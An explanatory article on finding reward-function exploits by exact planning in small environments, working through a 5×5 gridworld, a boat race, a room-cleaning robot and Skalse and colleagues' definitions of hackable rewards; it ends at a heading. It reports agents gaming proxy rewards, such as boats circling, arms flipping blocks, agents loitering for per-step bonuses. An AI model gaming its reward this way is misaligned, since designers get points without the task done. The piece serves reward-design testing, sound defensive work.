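# Exhaustive planning in small environments to find every exploit of a reward function

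## What is being searched, and what counts as an exploit

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. The score comes from a reward function, in practice a short piece of code that assigns a number to each step the agent takes. Designers write reward functions to represent a task, but the match is often imperfect, and an agent can sometimes earn the points without completing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

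Exhaustive planning is a way to look for such failures without training an agent. A tester specifies every situation that can arise in a small environment and every consequence of every action, then runs an algorithm that computes the highest score any behaviour could reach. The reward function is at fault if the top-scoring behaviour is a cheat. If every top-scoring behaviour is honest, no agent can earn more by cheating in that environment.

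### States, policies and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of such an environment. It consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a starting state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the probability of each move depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

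A boat race with a single state has all of these parts. The boat is on the course, and at every step it can circle or finish. Circling hits a floating block, earns 1 point and leaves the boat on the course. Finishing earns 5 points and ends the race. Here γ is 0.9, so a point counts in full now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

An exhaustive planner searches policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state, either with certainty (deterministic) or by chance (stochastic). A policy's return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects. Finishing at once has a return of 5. Circling forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A boat that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between finishing and circling gets about 5.45.

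The visit count F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Multiplying each visit count by the matching reward and adding up gives the return J:

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

For the coin-tossing boat, both visit counts are 0.909, so its score is 0.909 × 1 + 0.909 × 5 = 5.45. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) bases its theory on this sum because it is linear. The environment and the policy determine the visit counts, and the reward function supplies only the values they are multiplied by. The same visit counts can therefore be used to score the policy under a second reward function without running it again.

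### Proxy reward and true reward

Defining an exploit requires two reward functions. The proxy reward is the reward as written, which the agent is asked to maximize. The true reward is the one that would express what the designer wants. If the designer only wants the boat to finish, the true reward is 5 for finishing and 0 for blocks. An exploit is a policy with a high proxy return and a low true return, such as circling forever.

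| Chance of circling at each step | Visit count, circle | Visit count, finish | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always finish) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 5.12 | 4.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 5.45 | 4.55 |
| 0.99 | 9.08 | 0.09 | 9.54 | 0.46 |
| 1 (always circle) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The race is a simplified version of a real case. In the computer game Coast Runners, designers gave an agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe it alongside a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over. Their catalogue at DeepMind then held around 60 such cases, and Dharna,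 Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, have since added a collection of 26 surprising behaviours, some exploits and some genuine discoveries. An earlier post announcing a master list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits the term to behaviours that are clearly hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely poor. The definition by two returns also excludes poor solutions, since a clumsy agent scores badly on both.

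Researchers often write out both the proxy reward and the true reward for their environments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small grids a visible reward and a "performance function" hidden from the agent. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), the proxy counts the cells that a cheap sensor does not read as dirty, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin, so covering dirt with a rug raises only the proxy.

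Comparing how the two rewards order the policies measures an exploit without depending on the units of either reward. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) instead defines a "safety gap" by subtracting one return from the other. Doubling every number in the proxy changes this gap, although the policies keep exactly the same order and an agent has no reason to behave differently.

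The discount factor also affects whether an exploit is the best policy. Circling forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which exceeds the 5 points for finishing only when γ is above 0.8. At γ = 0.7 it is worth 3.33, so the best policy is to finish. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training agents with short planning horizons, describes a similar effect in a gridworld. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera that watches the hole ends the episode when a box goes in. An agent that optimizes one step at a time, guided by an approval signal, behaves as intended. With a long enough horizon, the agent blocks the camera with a box and collects the reward for both boxes. A tester who solves the environment with a shorter horizon than the one used in training can therefore miss an exploit.

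### The 5×5 gridworld

The usual test environment for this kind of work is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from cell to cell. The main example from here on is a gridworld from *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a paper about a browser tool for teaching reinforcement learning. S marks the start, G the goal, P a pit and W a wall, and rows and columns are numbered from 0.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
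|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | S | | | | |
| **1** | | W | | P | |
| **2** | | | | W | |
| **3** | | P | | | |
| **4** | | | | | G |

The agent moves up, down, left or right. Every move succeeds unless a wall or the edge of the board blocks it, in which case the agent stays put. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10 and falling into a pit gives −10, and either one ends the episode. Every other step gives −0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Excluding the two walls and the three cells that end the episode, there are 20 cells where the agent must choose among four actions, so a table of 80 rows describes the whole environment.

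The quickest route to the goal takes eight steps and has a discounted return of 6.38, the highest available, so the unedited reward does what its designer wants. The interesting cases are edited versions of this reward.

### Why training an agent is a weak test

Most designers test a reward function by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Language models now write many of the candidate rewards, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the same loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating it and revising the reward.

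When the trained agent behaves well, the reward may be sound, or the learning algorithm may have failed to find a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm might find an intricate unintended solution where a poorer one finds something closer to the intended outcome. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour shifts and the true reward drops sharply. Skalse and colleagues cite Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated runner, in which a later optimizer found a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

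Booth and colleagues measured how often the usual procedure goes wrong. They gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for a small gridworld, in which the agent has to drink before it can eat and should be fed for as many steps as possible. The researchers then solved the environment by value iteration (an exact planning method) under each submitted reward, and compared the resulting policy with the best one under the real task measure. They found that 53% of the rewards failed to encode the task in at least one layout. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, but with the two in opposite corners only 47% were. The participants included advanced undergraduates and had one hour in one domain, so the percentages may not carry over to a professional team with months to work. But these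 errors occurred on a grid no larger than 6×6, and every participant had trained agents on it before submitting.

A training run also tests the reward function and the algorithm together. Booth and colleagues trained two standard deep learning algorithms, DDQN and A2C, on the same reward function. DDQN got a cumulative task score of 232,055, and A2C got 107. Someone who had tried only A2C would probably have rejected the reward function.

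Trained agents can also appear to be reward hacking when they have only failed to learn the best policy. When Jueng changed the pits in the 5×5 grid from −10 to +5, all ten trained agents ended up in a pit. But going to the goal still earned more under the edited reward, 6.38 versus about 4.0 for the pit. The agents had fallen into the nearby pit so often that they hardly learned about the goal.

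An exact planner finds the highest achievable return in a fully known environment, to a stated tolerance. This removes doubt about whether a better optimizer would have done something else, though only in the environment it is given. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground by exploiting faulty physics. A planner using a table of that simulator's transitions could find the trick, but a table the tester wrote by hand with correct physics would not contain it.

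### What the method needs

The planner needs either a complete transition table or a simulator that the tester can reset to a chosen state to try each action from there. It also needs the reward code itself, because a description of what the code should do would leave out the mistakes the test is meant to find. With these it can find a proxy-optimal policy, which is one that no other policy beats on proxy return.

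To decide whether that policy is an exploit, the tester needs a true reward or a person who looks at what the policy does. Booth and colleagues assumed a true task measure, which they list as a limitation because such a measure is hard to specify in many settings. Leike and colleagues describe the true reward in real cases as implicit in the designer's wishes and inaccessible even to the designer. A person will therefore often have to judge the policy.

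People can recognize exploits well when the failure is visible. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of trained robots. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable reward.

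Other failures do not show on video. For simulated care robots, ratings of whether the task had been done correlated only weakly with the benchmark score (0.36, against 0.78 for simple arm tasks), and one policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. The study had only two raters, but it seems right that a person who inspects policies should see measurements as well as video. In a small environment, visit counts supply many of these measurements.

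### Three readings of "every exploit"

"High" proxy return and "low" true return leave room for interpretation, and so does a promise to find every exploit.

On the narrowest reading, the promise to find every exploit covers only policies that reach the maximum proxy return and have a low true return. The boat race has one such policy, which is to circle forever. In gridworlds, several policies often tie for the maximum. A planner that reports only one of them may report a policy with a high true return and miss an exploit with the same score, so the tester has to check all the tied policies. The next section shows how value iteration finds the maximum and the policies that reach it.

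A broader reading counts every bad policy that scores nearly as well as the best one. Skalse and colleagues call a policy ε-suboptimal if its return is within ε of the best possible. With ε set at 0.5, the policy in which the boat circles with probability 0.99 qualifies (it returns 9.54, against a maximum of 10), and so do infinitely many others. This reading matters because learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum, and Skalse and colleagues note that some known exploits were not optimal under their proxies. The tester chooses ε, and a small value excludes a loophole that earns two thirds of the maximum. The section "From the best exploit to the whole set" covers this reading.

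Under the widest reading, the search must find every pair of policies that the two rewards rank in strictly opposite order. If at least one such pair exists, the two reward functions are hackable in the formal sense explained in the section "When two rewards are hackable, and what enumeration can decide". Neither policy in the pair has to be an exploit in the everyday sense. A boat that circles with probability 0.2 scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than one that circles with probability 0.1, although both nearly always finish. Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict test because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through. They concede that it is arguably too strict, since a hackable pair of rewards does not guarantee that any agent will hack.

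A reward can pass the narrowest test and fail the widest. Suppose the designer of the 5×5 grid thinks a fall should carry a penalty of 100, ten times the penalty in the code. The eight-step route to the goal is best under both rewards, so no best-scoring policy is bad. But the two rewards rank some other policies differently. An agent that paces between two empty cells forever has a return of −2 under both. A reckless agent that reaches the goal in eight steps nine times out of ten, and otherwise walks into the nearest pit in four, has a proxy return of 4.86 and a true return of −2.86. An agent that switched from pacing to the reckless policy during training would gain almost seven points on the proxy while its true return fell, and a tester who looked only at the optimum would have missed this.

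## Value iteration finds the highest-scoring behaviour

Value iteration, a method from the 1950s, finds the best policy in a small environment by scoring cells instead of policies. In the 5×5 grid, this takes a few hundred small calculations. Listing and scoring every policy would be impractical even there, because 20 cells with four actions each allow 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about 1.1 trillion.

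Leaving out policies that choose actions at random does not lower the maximum score. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* relies on Bellman's result that, with discounted rewards, some deterministic policy always reaches the maximum.

### The Bellman update

The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the highest return that any policy can collect from that state onwards. Value iteration keeps one estimate V(s) for each state, starts from an arbitrary guess, and repeatedly applies the Bellman update:

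V(s) ← max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Each move in the 5×5 grid has only one possible outcome, so the sum has one term. The new estimate is then the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. States that end the episode have a value of 0 because no reward follows them.

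One pass over all the states is called a sweep. In the grid, a sweep evaluates all 80 actions. If every estimate starts at 0, the first sweep gives the two cells beside the goal a value of 10 and every other cell −0.1. The second sweep gives the cells two steps from the goal −0.1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.4. Each later sweep extends the correct values one step farther from the goal.

| Steps to the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
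|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | 10 | 9.40 | 8.83 | 8.29 | 7.77 | 7.29 | 6.82 | 6.38 |

The start is eight steps away, so its value is correct after eight sweeps, and a ninth sweep changes nothing. The nine sweeps take 720 evaluations. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the updates can come in any order, provided every state keeps being updated. If the planner works backwards from the bottom right corner and uses each new value immediately, it solves the unedited grid in a single sweep of 80 evaluations.

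In general, the computation needed for a sweep is proportional to the number of actions and to the square of the number of states, since any action might lead to any state. When each action has only a few possible outcomes, as in most gridworlds, the computation grows in proportion to the number of states.

### When to stop

In environments with loops or chance outcomes, the estimates may approach their limits without ever reaching them, so the planner needs a stopping rule. Kaelbling and colleagues give one that comes with a guarantee. If no estimate changes by more than ε between two sweeps, then the policy that picks the best-looking action in every state (the greedy policy) falls short of the optimum by at most

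2εγ / (1 − γ)

in any state. At γ = 0.95 the bound is 38ε. A tester who stops when the largest change is 0.01 therefore knows only that the policy is within 0.38 of the best possible return. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 198ε. The number of sweeps also rises as γ approaches 1, because rewards further in the future begin to matter.

The bound describes the worst case, and the greedy policy often becomes optimal long before the value estimates converge. A tester looking for exploits should still use a small ε, because an exploit may score only slightly higher than the honest policy. Jueng ran value iteration on the grid to a tolerance of 10⁻¹², which guarantees an error below 10⁻¹⁰.

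### Reading off the optimal actions

Once the values have converged, the optimal actions in a state are those whose reward plus discounted next value equals the value of the state:

A*(s) = { a : R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) = V*(s) }

Because computers round numbers, Jueng counted two actions as tied when their values differed by less than 10⁻⁹. In the unedited grid, 25 of the 80 actions are optimal. Five cells, including the start, have two optimal actions each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 optimal deterministic policies and eight shortest routes from the start to the goal.

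Any policy that uses only actions from these sets is optimal, even if it chooses among them at random. The tester can check all the tied policies with just one more run of value iteration. Before this run, the tester deletes every action outside the optimal sets from the table, replaces the proxy reward with the true reward, and replaces the maximum with a minimum. The result is the lowest true return of any proxy-optimal policy. If that return is acceptable, none of the tied policies is an exploit.

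### Policy iteration

Policy iteration reaches the same optimum by improving a whole policy at a time. It starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its value in every state by solving a set of linear equations, one per state (20 in the grid). In each state it then switches to the action that looks best under those values. It repeats both steps until no switch improves the policy. Every round produces a strictly better policy, and there are finitely many policies, so the process must end, and it ends at an exact optimum.

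Policy iteration takes more computation per round than value iteration takes per sweep, but it usually needs far fewer rounds. In *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, Mansour and Singh (1999) proved that it takes at most on the order of kⁿ/n rounds for n states and k actions. For the grid, that limit is tens of billions of rounds, which is of little use for predicting how many are needed in practice. They also note that it is hard to construct an environment in which the standard version takes more rounds than there are states.

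### Two edits to the pit reward

Jueng used value iteration to check Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that works without a transition table. A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each action in each state from the moves it makes. In these experiments, it chose a random action with probability 0.3 and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value.

The first comparison used the unedited reward. After 50,000 episodes, the learned policy chose an optimal action in 98.5% of the cells on average over ten runs, and the worst run had one wrong cell out of 20. The largest error in the learned values averaged 0.34. The remaining mistakes were in cells far from the start, which the agent rarely visited. Value iteration avoids this problem because it updates every cell in every sweep.

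With the +5 pit reward described earlier, all ten agents ended up in a pit, while the planner still went to the goal. All 600 training episodes in each run also ended in a pit. The pit is four steps from the start and the goal is eight, so the agent finds the pit first, and the +5 then spreads back through the learned values. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and admits first misreading it as reward hacking.

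With the pit reward set to +20, the planner went to the nearest pit, for a return of 16.86. The trained agents did the same in all ten runs, so the fault was in the reward function rather than in the learning.

| Pit reward | Return for the goal | Return for the nearest pit | Planner goes to | Q-learning ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (unedited) | 6.38 | −8.86 | goal | goal |
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | goal | pit, 10 of 10 runs |
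| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | pit | pit, 10 of 10 runs |

In both edited cases the agent walks into a pit, so only the planner's result distinguishes the two causes. More exploration would help at +5, but at +20 it would only make the agent find the pit sooner.

The +5 reward passes a test of the optimum but is not sound. Under the original reward, which expresses what the designer wants, walking to the pit returns −8.86. Pacing between two empty cells returns −2 under both rewards. The designer would therefore prefer pacing, but the edited reward ranks the pit higher, so it fails the strictest test from the previous section. Agents that explore poorly would still end up in pits.

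### The threshold between the two cases

Somewhere between +5 and +20 the pit becomes the better destination, and simple algebra gives the exact point. Suppose the agent takes n steps to reach a cell that ends the episode with reward X. It pays 0.1 for each of the first n − 1 steps and then collects X, so its return is

0.95ⁿ⁻¹ × X − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻²) = 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ × (X + 2) − 2

The 2 is 0.1 / (1 − 0.95), the discounted cost of walking forever. Let D be the distance to the goal, d the distance to the pit and P the pit reward. The goal returns 0.95^(D−1) × 12 − 2 and the pit returns 0.95^(d−1) × (P + 2) − 2. The pit wins when

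P > 0.95^(D−d) × 12 − 2

From the start cell, D = 8 and d = 4, so the threshold is 0.8145 × 12 − 2 = 7.774. Jueng found the same number by bisection on the pit reward, solving the grid for each value tried.

An agent heading for the pit eventually stands beside it, five steps from the goal. In the table of values, continuing to the goal from there is worth 7.77, so stepping into the pit is better only if its reward exceeds that threshold.

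Because the formula depends only on D − d, the threshold is not the same everywhere in the grid.

| D − d | Number of cells | Pit reward above which the pit is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (includes the start) | 9 | 7.77 |
| 2 | 6 | 8.83 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 |
| −2 | 2 | 11.30 |

With a pit reward of 8, the planner goes to a pit from nine cells and to the goal from the other eleven. A tester who started the agent only in the centre of the board would approve this reward, although it fails from the usual start. Value iteration computes the optimal actions for all 20 cells, so the tester can check every one without more planning. On larger boards D − d can be much bigger, which lowers the threshold (see "From the small environment to the large one").

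Rewards near the threshold also show why the stopping rule matters. At a pit reward of 7.8, going to the pit from the start state scores 0.022 more than going to the goal. The planner is guaranteed to choose the pit only if 38ε is smaller than that gap, so ε must be below 0.0006.

### A reward for every step

An agent can also exploit a reward by never finishing. Suppose a designer wants the agent to stay out of the pits and replaces the cost of 0.1 with a payment of c for every step that does not end the episode, including bumps into walls. Wandering forever then returns c / (1 − 0.95) = 20c. Reaching the goal in n steps returns

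20c + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ × (10 − 20c)

If 20c is less than 10, the second term is positive and the agent does best by finishing quickly. If 20c is more than 10, finishing lowers the agent's return at any distance. The threshold is therefore c = 10 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.5.

At c = 0.6, a policy that never finishes returns 12, while the eight-step route to the goal returns 10.60. The 71 of 80 actions that avoid the goal and the pits are all optimal. About 83 billion deterministic policies tie for the maximum. None of them reaches the goal, and their true return is −2.

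At c = 0.5, finishing and wandering both return 10, and so does wandering for a while before finishing. A planner that outputs only one optimal policy might well choose the eight-step route, which would make the reward look sound. Solving again over the tied actions, this time for the lowest true reward, gives −2 and exposes the problem.

At c = 0.6, value iteration starting from 0 closes 5% of the remaining gap to 12 in each sweep, so it needs about 500 sweeps to meet Jueng's tolerance, though its greedy policy is already optimal after the first sweep. Policy iteration, started from a shortest-route policy, finds the optimal policy after one improvement and needs one more round to confirm it.

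If the episode must end after a fixed number of steps, the best plan at c = 0.6 is to loiter and take the goal on the last step allowed, so an observer might record a success. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour delaying the end of an episode.

As in the boat race, whether looping is optimal depends on the discount factor, because the reward per step must exceed 10 × (1 − γ). A reward of 0.3 per step is harmless at γ = 0.95, where the threshold is 0.5, but makes wandering optimal at γ = 0.99, where the threshold is 0.1. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a small environment in which the best action differs depending on whether reward is summed over five steps, discounted by a factor of 0.9 or averaged over the long run.

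### Bonuses that cannot change the optimum

Designers often add bonuses for progress, known as reward shaping, because an agent that earns points only at the goal may take a long time to find it. These bonuses can create loops of their own. Suppose the 5×5 grid gives an extra 2 points for every step that shortens the route to the goal, with no extra penalty for steps in the other direction. The eight-step route now returns 19.84. Walking to the cell beside the goal and then stepping away and back forever returns 23.68, because half of the back-and-forth steps earn the bonus. Any bonus above 1.37 makes the loop score higher than the eight-step route.

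In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides).

The 1999 paper that Klassen presents gives the standard remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can safely add any reward of the form

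F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. A step towards a state with a higher potential earns points, and a step back loses them. Over a whole episode almost everything cancels. The term γΦ(s′) from one step, discounted, is exactly offset by the −Φ(s′) at the next step, and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same constant, so their order does not change.

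In the grid, let Φ be −2 times the number of steps to the goal, and 0 in the goal and the pits. From the cell beside the goal, a step away earns a bonus of −1.8 and the step back earns 2.1. Repeated forever, these bonuses add up to 2 after discounting, the same as the bonus for stepping into the goal. The agent therefore gains no advantage by moving back and forth, and finishing is still 12 points better, as it was before the bonus was added.

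Klassen notes that the same shift applies to the value of every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. A bonus of this kind cannot change the ranking of any two policies with the same start, so on its own it passes the strictest of the three tests. However, it does not repair an existing fault, so if the pit already gives a reward of +20, the pit remains optimal after shaping.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists two conditions for the guarantee. The potential must be bounded when episodes can go on forever, and in tasks that end, the final potential must not depend on the agent's actions. The usual way to meet the second condition is to set the potential to 0 in every state that ends the episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that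 each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but nothing subtracts what the last step adds. For example, leaving a potential of 20 on the pits in the unedited grid would have the same effect as raising the pit reward by 0.95 × 20 = 19, from −10 to +9. That is above the threshold of 7.774, so the optimal policy from the start would go to a pit.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, meaning that any other kind of bonus changes the optimum in at least one environment. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, as Bahrpeyma stresses. In the grid, for example, a bonus of 0.4 per step is not potential-based, yet the shortest route to the goal remains optimal. The theorem lets a designer approve a potential-based bonus for every environment without solving any of them. Other bonuses can be checked by solving one environment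 at a time.

A bonus that doesn't change the optimal behaviour can still affect training. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with PPO, a common deep learning algorithm, on 9×9 grids where the agent sees only nearby cells. On a grid with a strip of lava, a potential based on straight-line distance raised the share of early training episodes that ended in the lava from 22.5% to 53.3%. This potential is negative everywhere except in end states such as lava, so stepping into the lava earns a bonus. On the same grid, a potential based on the shortest path around the obstacles helped agents learn faster.

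They also tried a bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat. None of the 20 agents learned the task, and nearly every test episode ended in a loop. They estimated that stepping back and forth between two cells earned up to about 2.0 points, roughly as much as reaching the goal. These values are too close to tell from the training runs whether the agents had found the best policy under a bad reward or had got stuck, as Jueng's agents did at +5. Solving the same grids exactly would show which.

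### What one solve returns

A single run of value iteration returns the optimal value of every state and the optimal actions in it. The same calculation gives how much the agent would lose by taking any other action once and behaving optimally afterwards. These results are enough to decide whether the best-scoring behaviour is a cheat, but they do not list the loopholes.

Suppose a faulty edit pays +20 in the upper pit and +15 in the lower one. From the start, the upper pit returns 16.86 and the lower one 12.58, and both beat the 6.38 for the goal. Yet entering the lower pit is not optimal from any cell. Even from the cells beside it, the upper pit is at most five steps away and returns at least 15.92, which is more than 15. The tester therefore sees only the upper pit exploit, and the lower one becomes optimal only after someone corrects the first.

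## When two rewards are hackable, and what enumeration can decide

Skalse and colleagues' first example is a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Its owner values a clean attic at 1 point, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the coded reward gives 1 point for each clean room. The robot has only eight deterministic policies, so a tester can list them all.

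| Rooms cleaned | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 1 | 3 |
| attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
| attic and kitchen | 2 | 4 |
| bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 4.5 |
| all three | 3 | 5.5 |

Cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns more under the coded reward than cleaning the kitchen, but the owner would rather have the kitchen clean. This is the only one of the 28 possible pairs of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order. The best policy under the coded reward cleans all three rooms, which is also what the owner likes best, so a planner that computes only the optimum misses the disagreement. The robot can exploit it only before it reaches that policy. If it has learned to clean the kitchen and then switches to the other two rooms, it gains a point while the owner loses half a point.

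### Four definitions

Skalse and colleagues define four terms for comparing two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, in a given environment. All four depend on the set of policies the tester considers.

- R₁ and R₂ are hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Otherwise they are unhackable.
- They are equivalent if they put all the policies in the same order, ties included.
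- A reward is trivial if every policy in the set has the same return under it.
- R₂ is a simplification of R₁ if it keeps every tie in R₁, reverses no strict preference, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie.

A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so it is unhackable with respect to every reward, but it is useless as an instruction. Other unhackable proxies can also leave work undone. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1 point, so the true reward for attic, bedroom and kitchen is [1, 1, 1], and the coded proxy omits the kitchen, [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable, yet a robot that leaves the kitchen dirty ties for the highest proxy return and gets 2 of the 3 true points.

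An unhackable pair guarantees that at least one proxy-optimal policy is also optimal under the true reward. If a truly optimal policy doesn't maximize the proxy, every proxy-optimal policy scores higher than it on the proxy and so must do at least as well on the true reward. But when a truly optimal policy does maximize the proxy, other proxy-optimal policies may do worse on the true reward, so the tester still has to check the lowest true return among all proxy-optimal policies.

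### Safe changes that add up to an unsafe one

The reward [1, 0, 0], which gives a point only for cleaning the attic, is hackable with respect to [1, 1, 1]. The robot earns more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values twice as highly. But [1, 0, 0] is unhackable with respect to [1, 1, 0]. Any policy that cleans the attic earns at least 1 point under [1, 1, 0], and any policy that skips it earns at most 1, so the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders.

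A designer who drops the kitchen and then the bedroom, comparing each version only with the previous one, would therefore approve both changes and end up with a hackable reward. Because unhackability is not transitive, a tester has to compare every new version with the true reward.

Rounding has a similar limit. If the owner's values are [1, 1.5, 2], giving 1 point for every room is a simplification. The reward becomes hackable when the kitchen is worth more than 2.5, the combined value of the other two rooms. With the kitchen at 3, the designer could use [1, 1, 2] instead, which makes some policies tie but reverses none of the owner's preferences. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a designer can leave out. Roughly, the omitted details together must not matter more than any single detail that the reward keeps.

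### Why chance makes nearly every proxy hackable

All the examples so far assume a robot that never acts at random. If it can, the safe case in the code, with true values [1, 1.5, 2] and a proxy of 1 point per room, becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time gets a proxy return of 1.5 and a true return of 1.75. Cleaning only the kitchen gets a lower proxy return, 1, but a higher true return, 2.

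Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues covers this case in general. If the policy set contains an open set, then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the policy set are also equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with sufficiently close action probabilities. The policies that give every action a positive probability in every state form an open set, so the theorem applies to the set of all stochastic policies.

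This is because return is linear in visit counts. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, then policies with the same return under R₁ lie on a flat slice through the space, and the slices for different returns are parallel. The same is true for R₂. If the slices for R₂ are not parallel to those for R₁, then from any point there are directions in which return under R₁ rises while return under R₂ falls. When policies fill the space around the point, one of them lies in such a direction, so it has a higher return than the starting policy under R₁ and a lower return under R₂. The only way to avoid this is for both returns to rise fastest in the same direction, in which case R₁ and R₂ put all policies in the same order.

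The proof turns this picture into four steps.

1. A lemma shows that an open set of policies corresponds to an open set of visit counts, with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. In the 5×5 grid that is 60, because each of the 20 cells has three action probabilities that can vary freely.
2. Take any two policies that tie under R₁. Near some policy inside the open set, find two others whose visit counts differ from each other in the same direction but by a much smaller amount.
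3. The slices of R₁ and R₂ through that neighbourhood must coincide, or some nearby policy would make the pair hackable. The two nearby policies therefore tie under R₂ as well.
4. By linearity, so do the original two.

Every tie under one reward is then a tie under the other, and since no strict preference is reversed, the orders are identical.

A shorter argument works for policies that can toss one weighted coin at the outset and remember the result. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Using the coin to choose between these two policies gives every return in between. Suppose that under R₁ another policy has the same return as a mixture with a 40% chance of the best policy, but under R₂ it matches a mixture with a 60% chance. The 50% mixture then beats that policy under R₁ and loses to it under R₂, which contradicts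 unhackability. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, so both rewards rank the policies in the same order. Policies without memory need the longer proof because they can't remember the toss. In a hallway, they can't choose a direction at random once and keep to it, and must instead choose left or right afresh at every step.

Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues show that the set of policies within ε of the best return contains an open set for any positive ε, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. The 5×5 grid again gives an example, where the designer wants a pit penalty of 100 but the code applies 10. One route from the start reaches the goal in ten steps instead of eight and returns 5.56 under both rewards. An agent that takes the eight-step route along the top row, but steps into the upper pit one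 time in twenty, returns 5.62 on the proxy and 1.76 on the true reward. Both policies are within one point of the best proxy return, 6.38, but the two rewards rank them in opposite order.

If the agent never acts at random, the same two penalties are equivalent. A deterministic policy either reaches the goal, falls into a pit, or wanders forever. Both rewards rank an early goal highest, followed by a late goal, wandering, a late fall and an early fall. A tester who enumerated all 1.1 trillion deterministic policies would find no disagreement between the rewards, even under the strictest test. But agents such as Jueng's act at random part of the time during training, so the policy set should include the random behaviour that training produces.

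### Checking whether two rewards are equivalent

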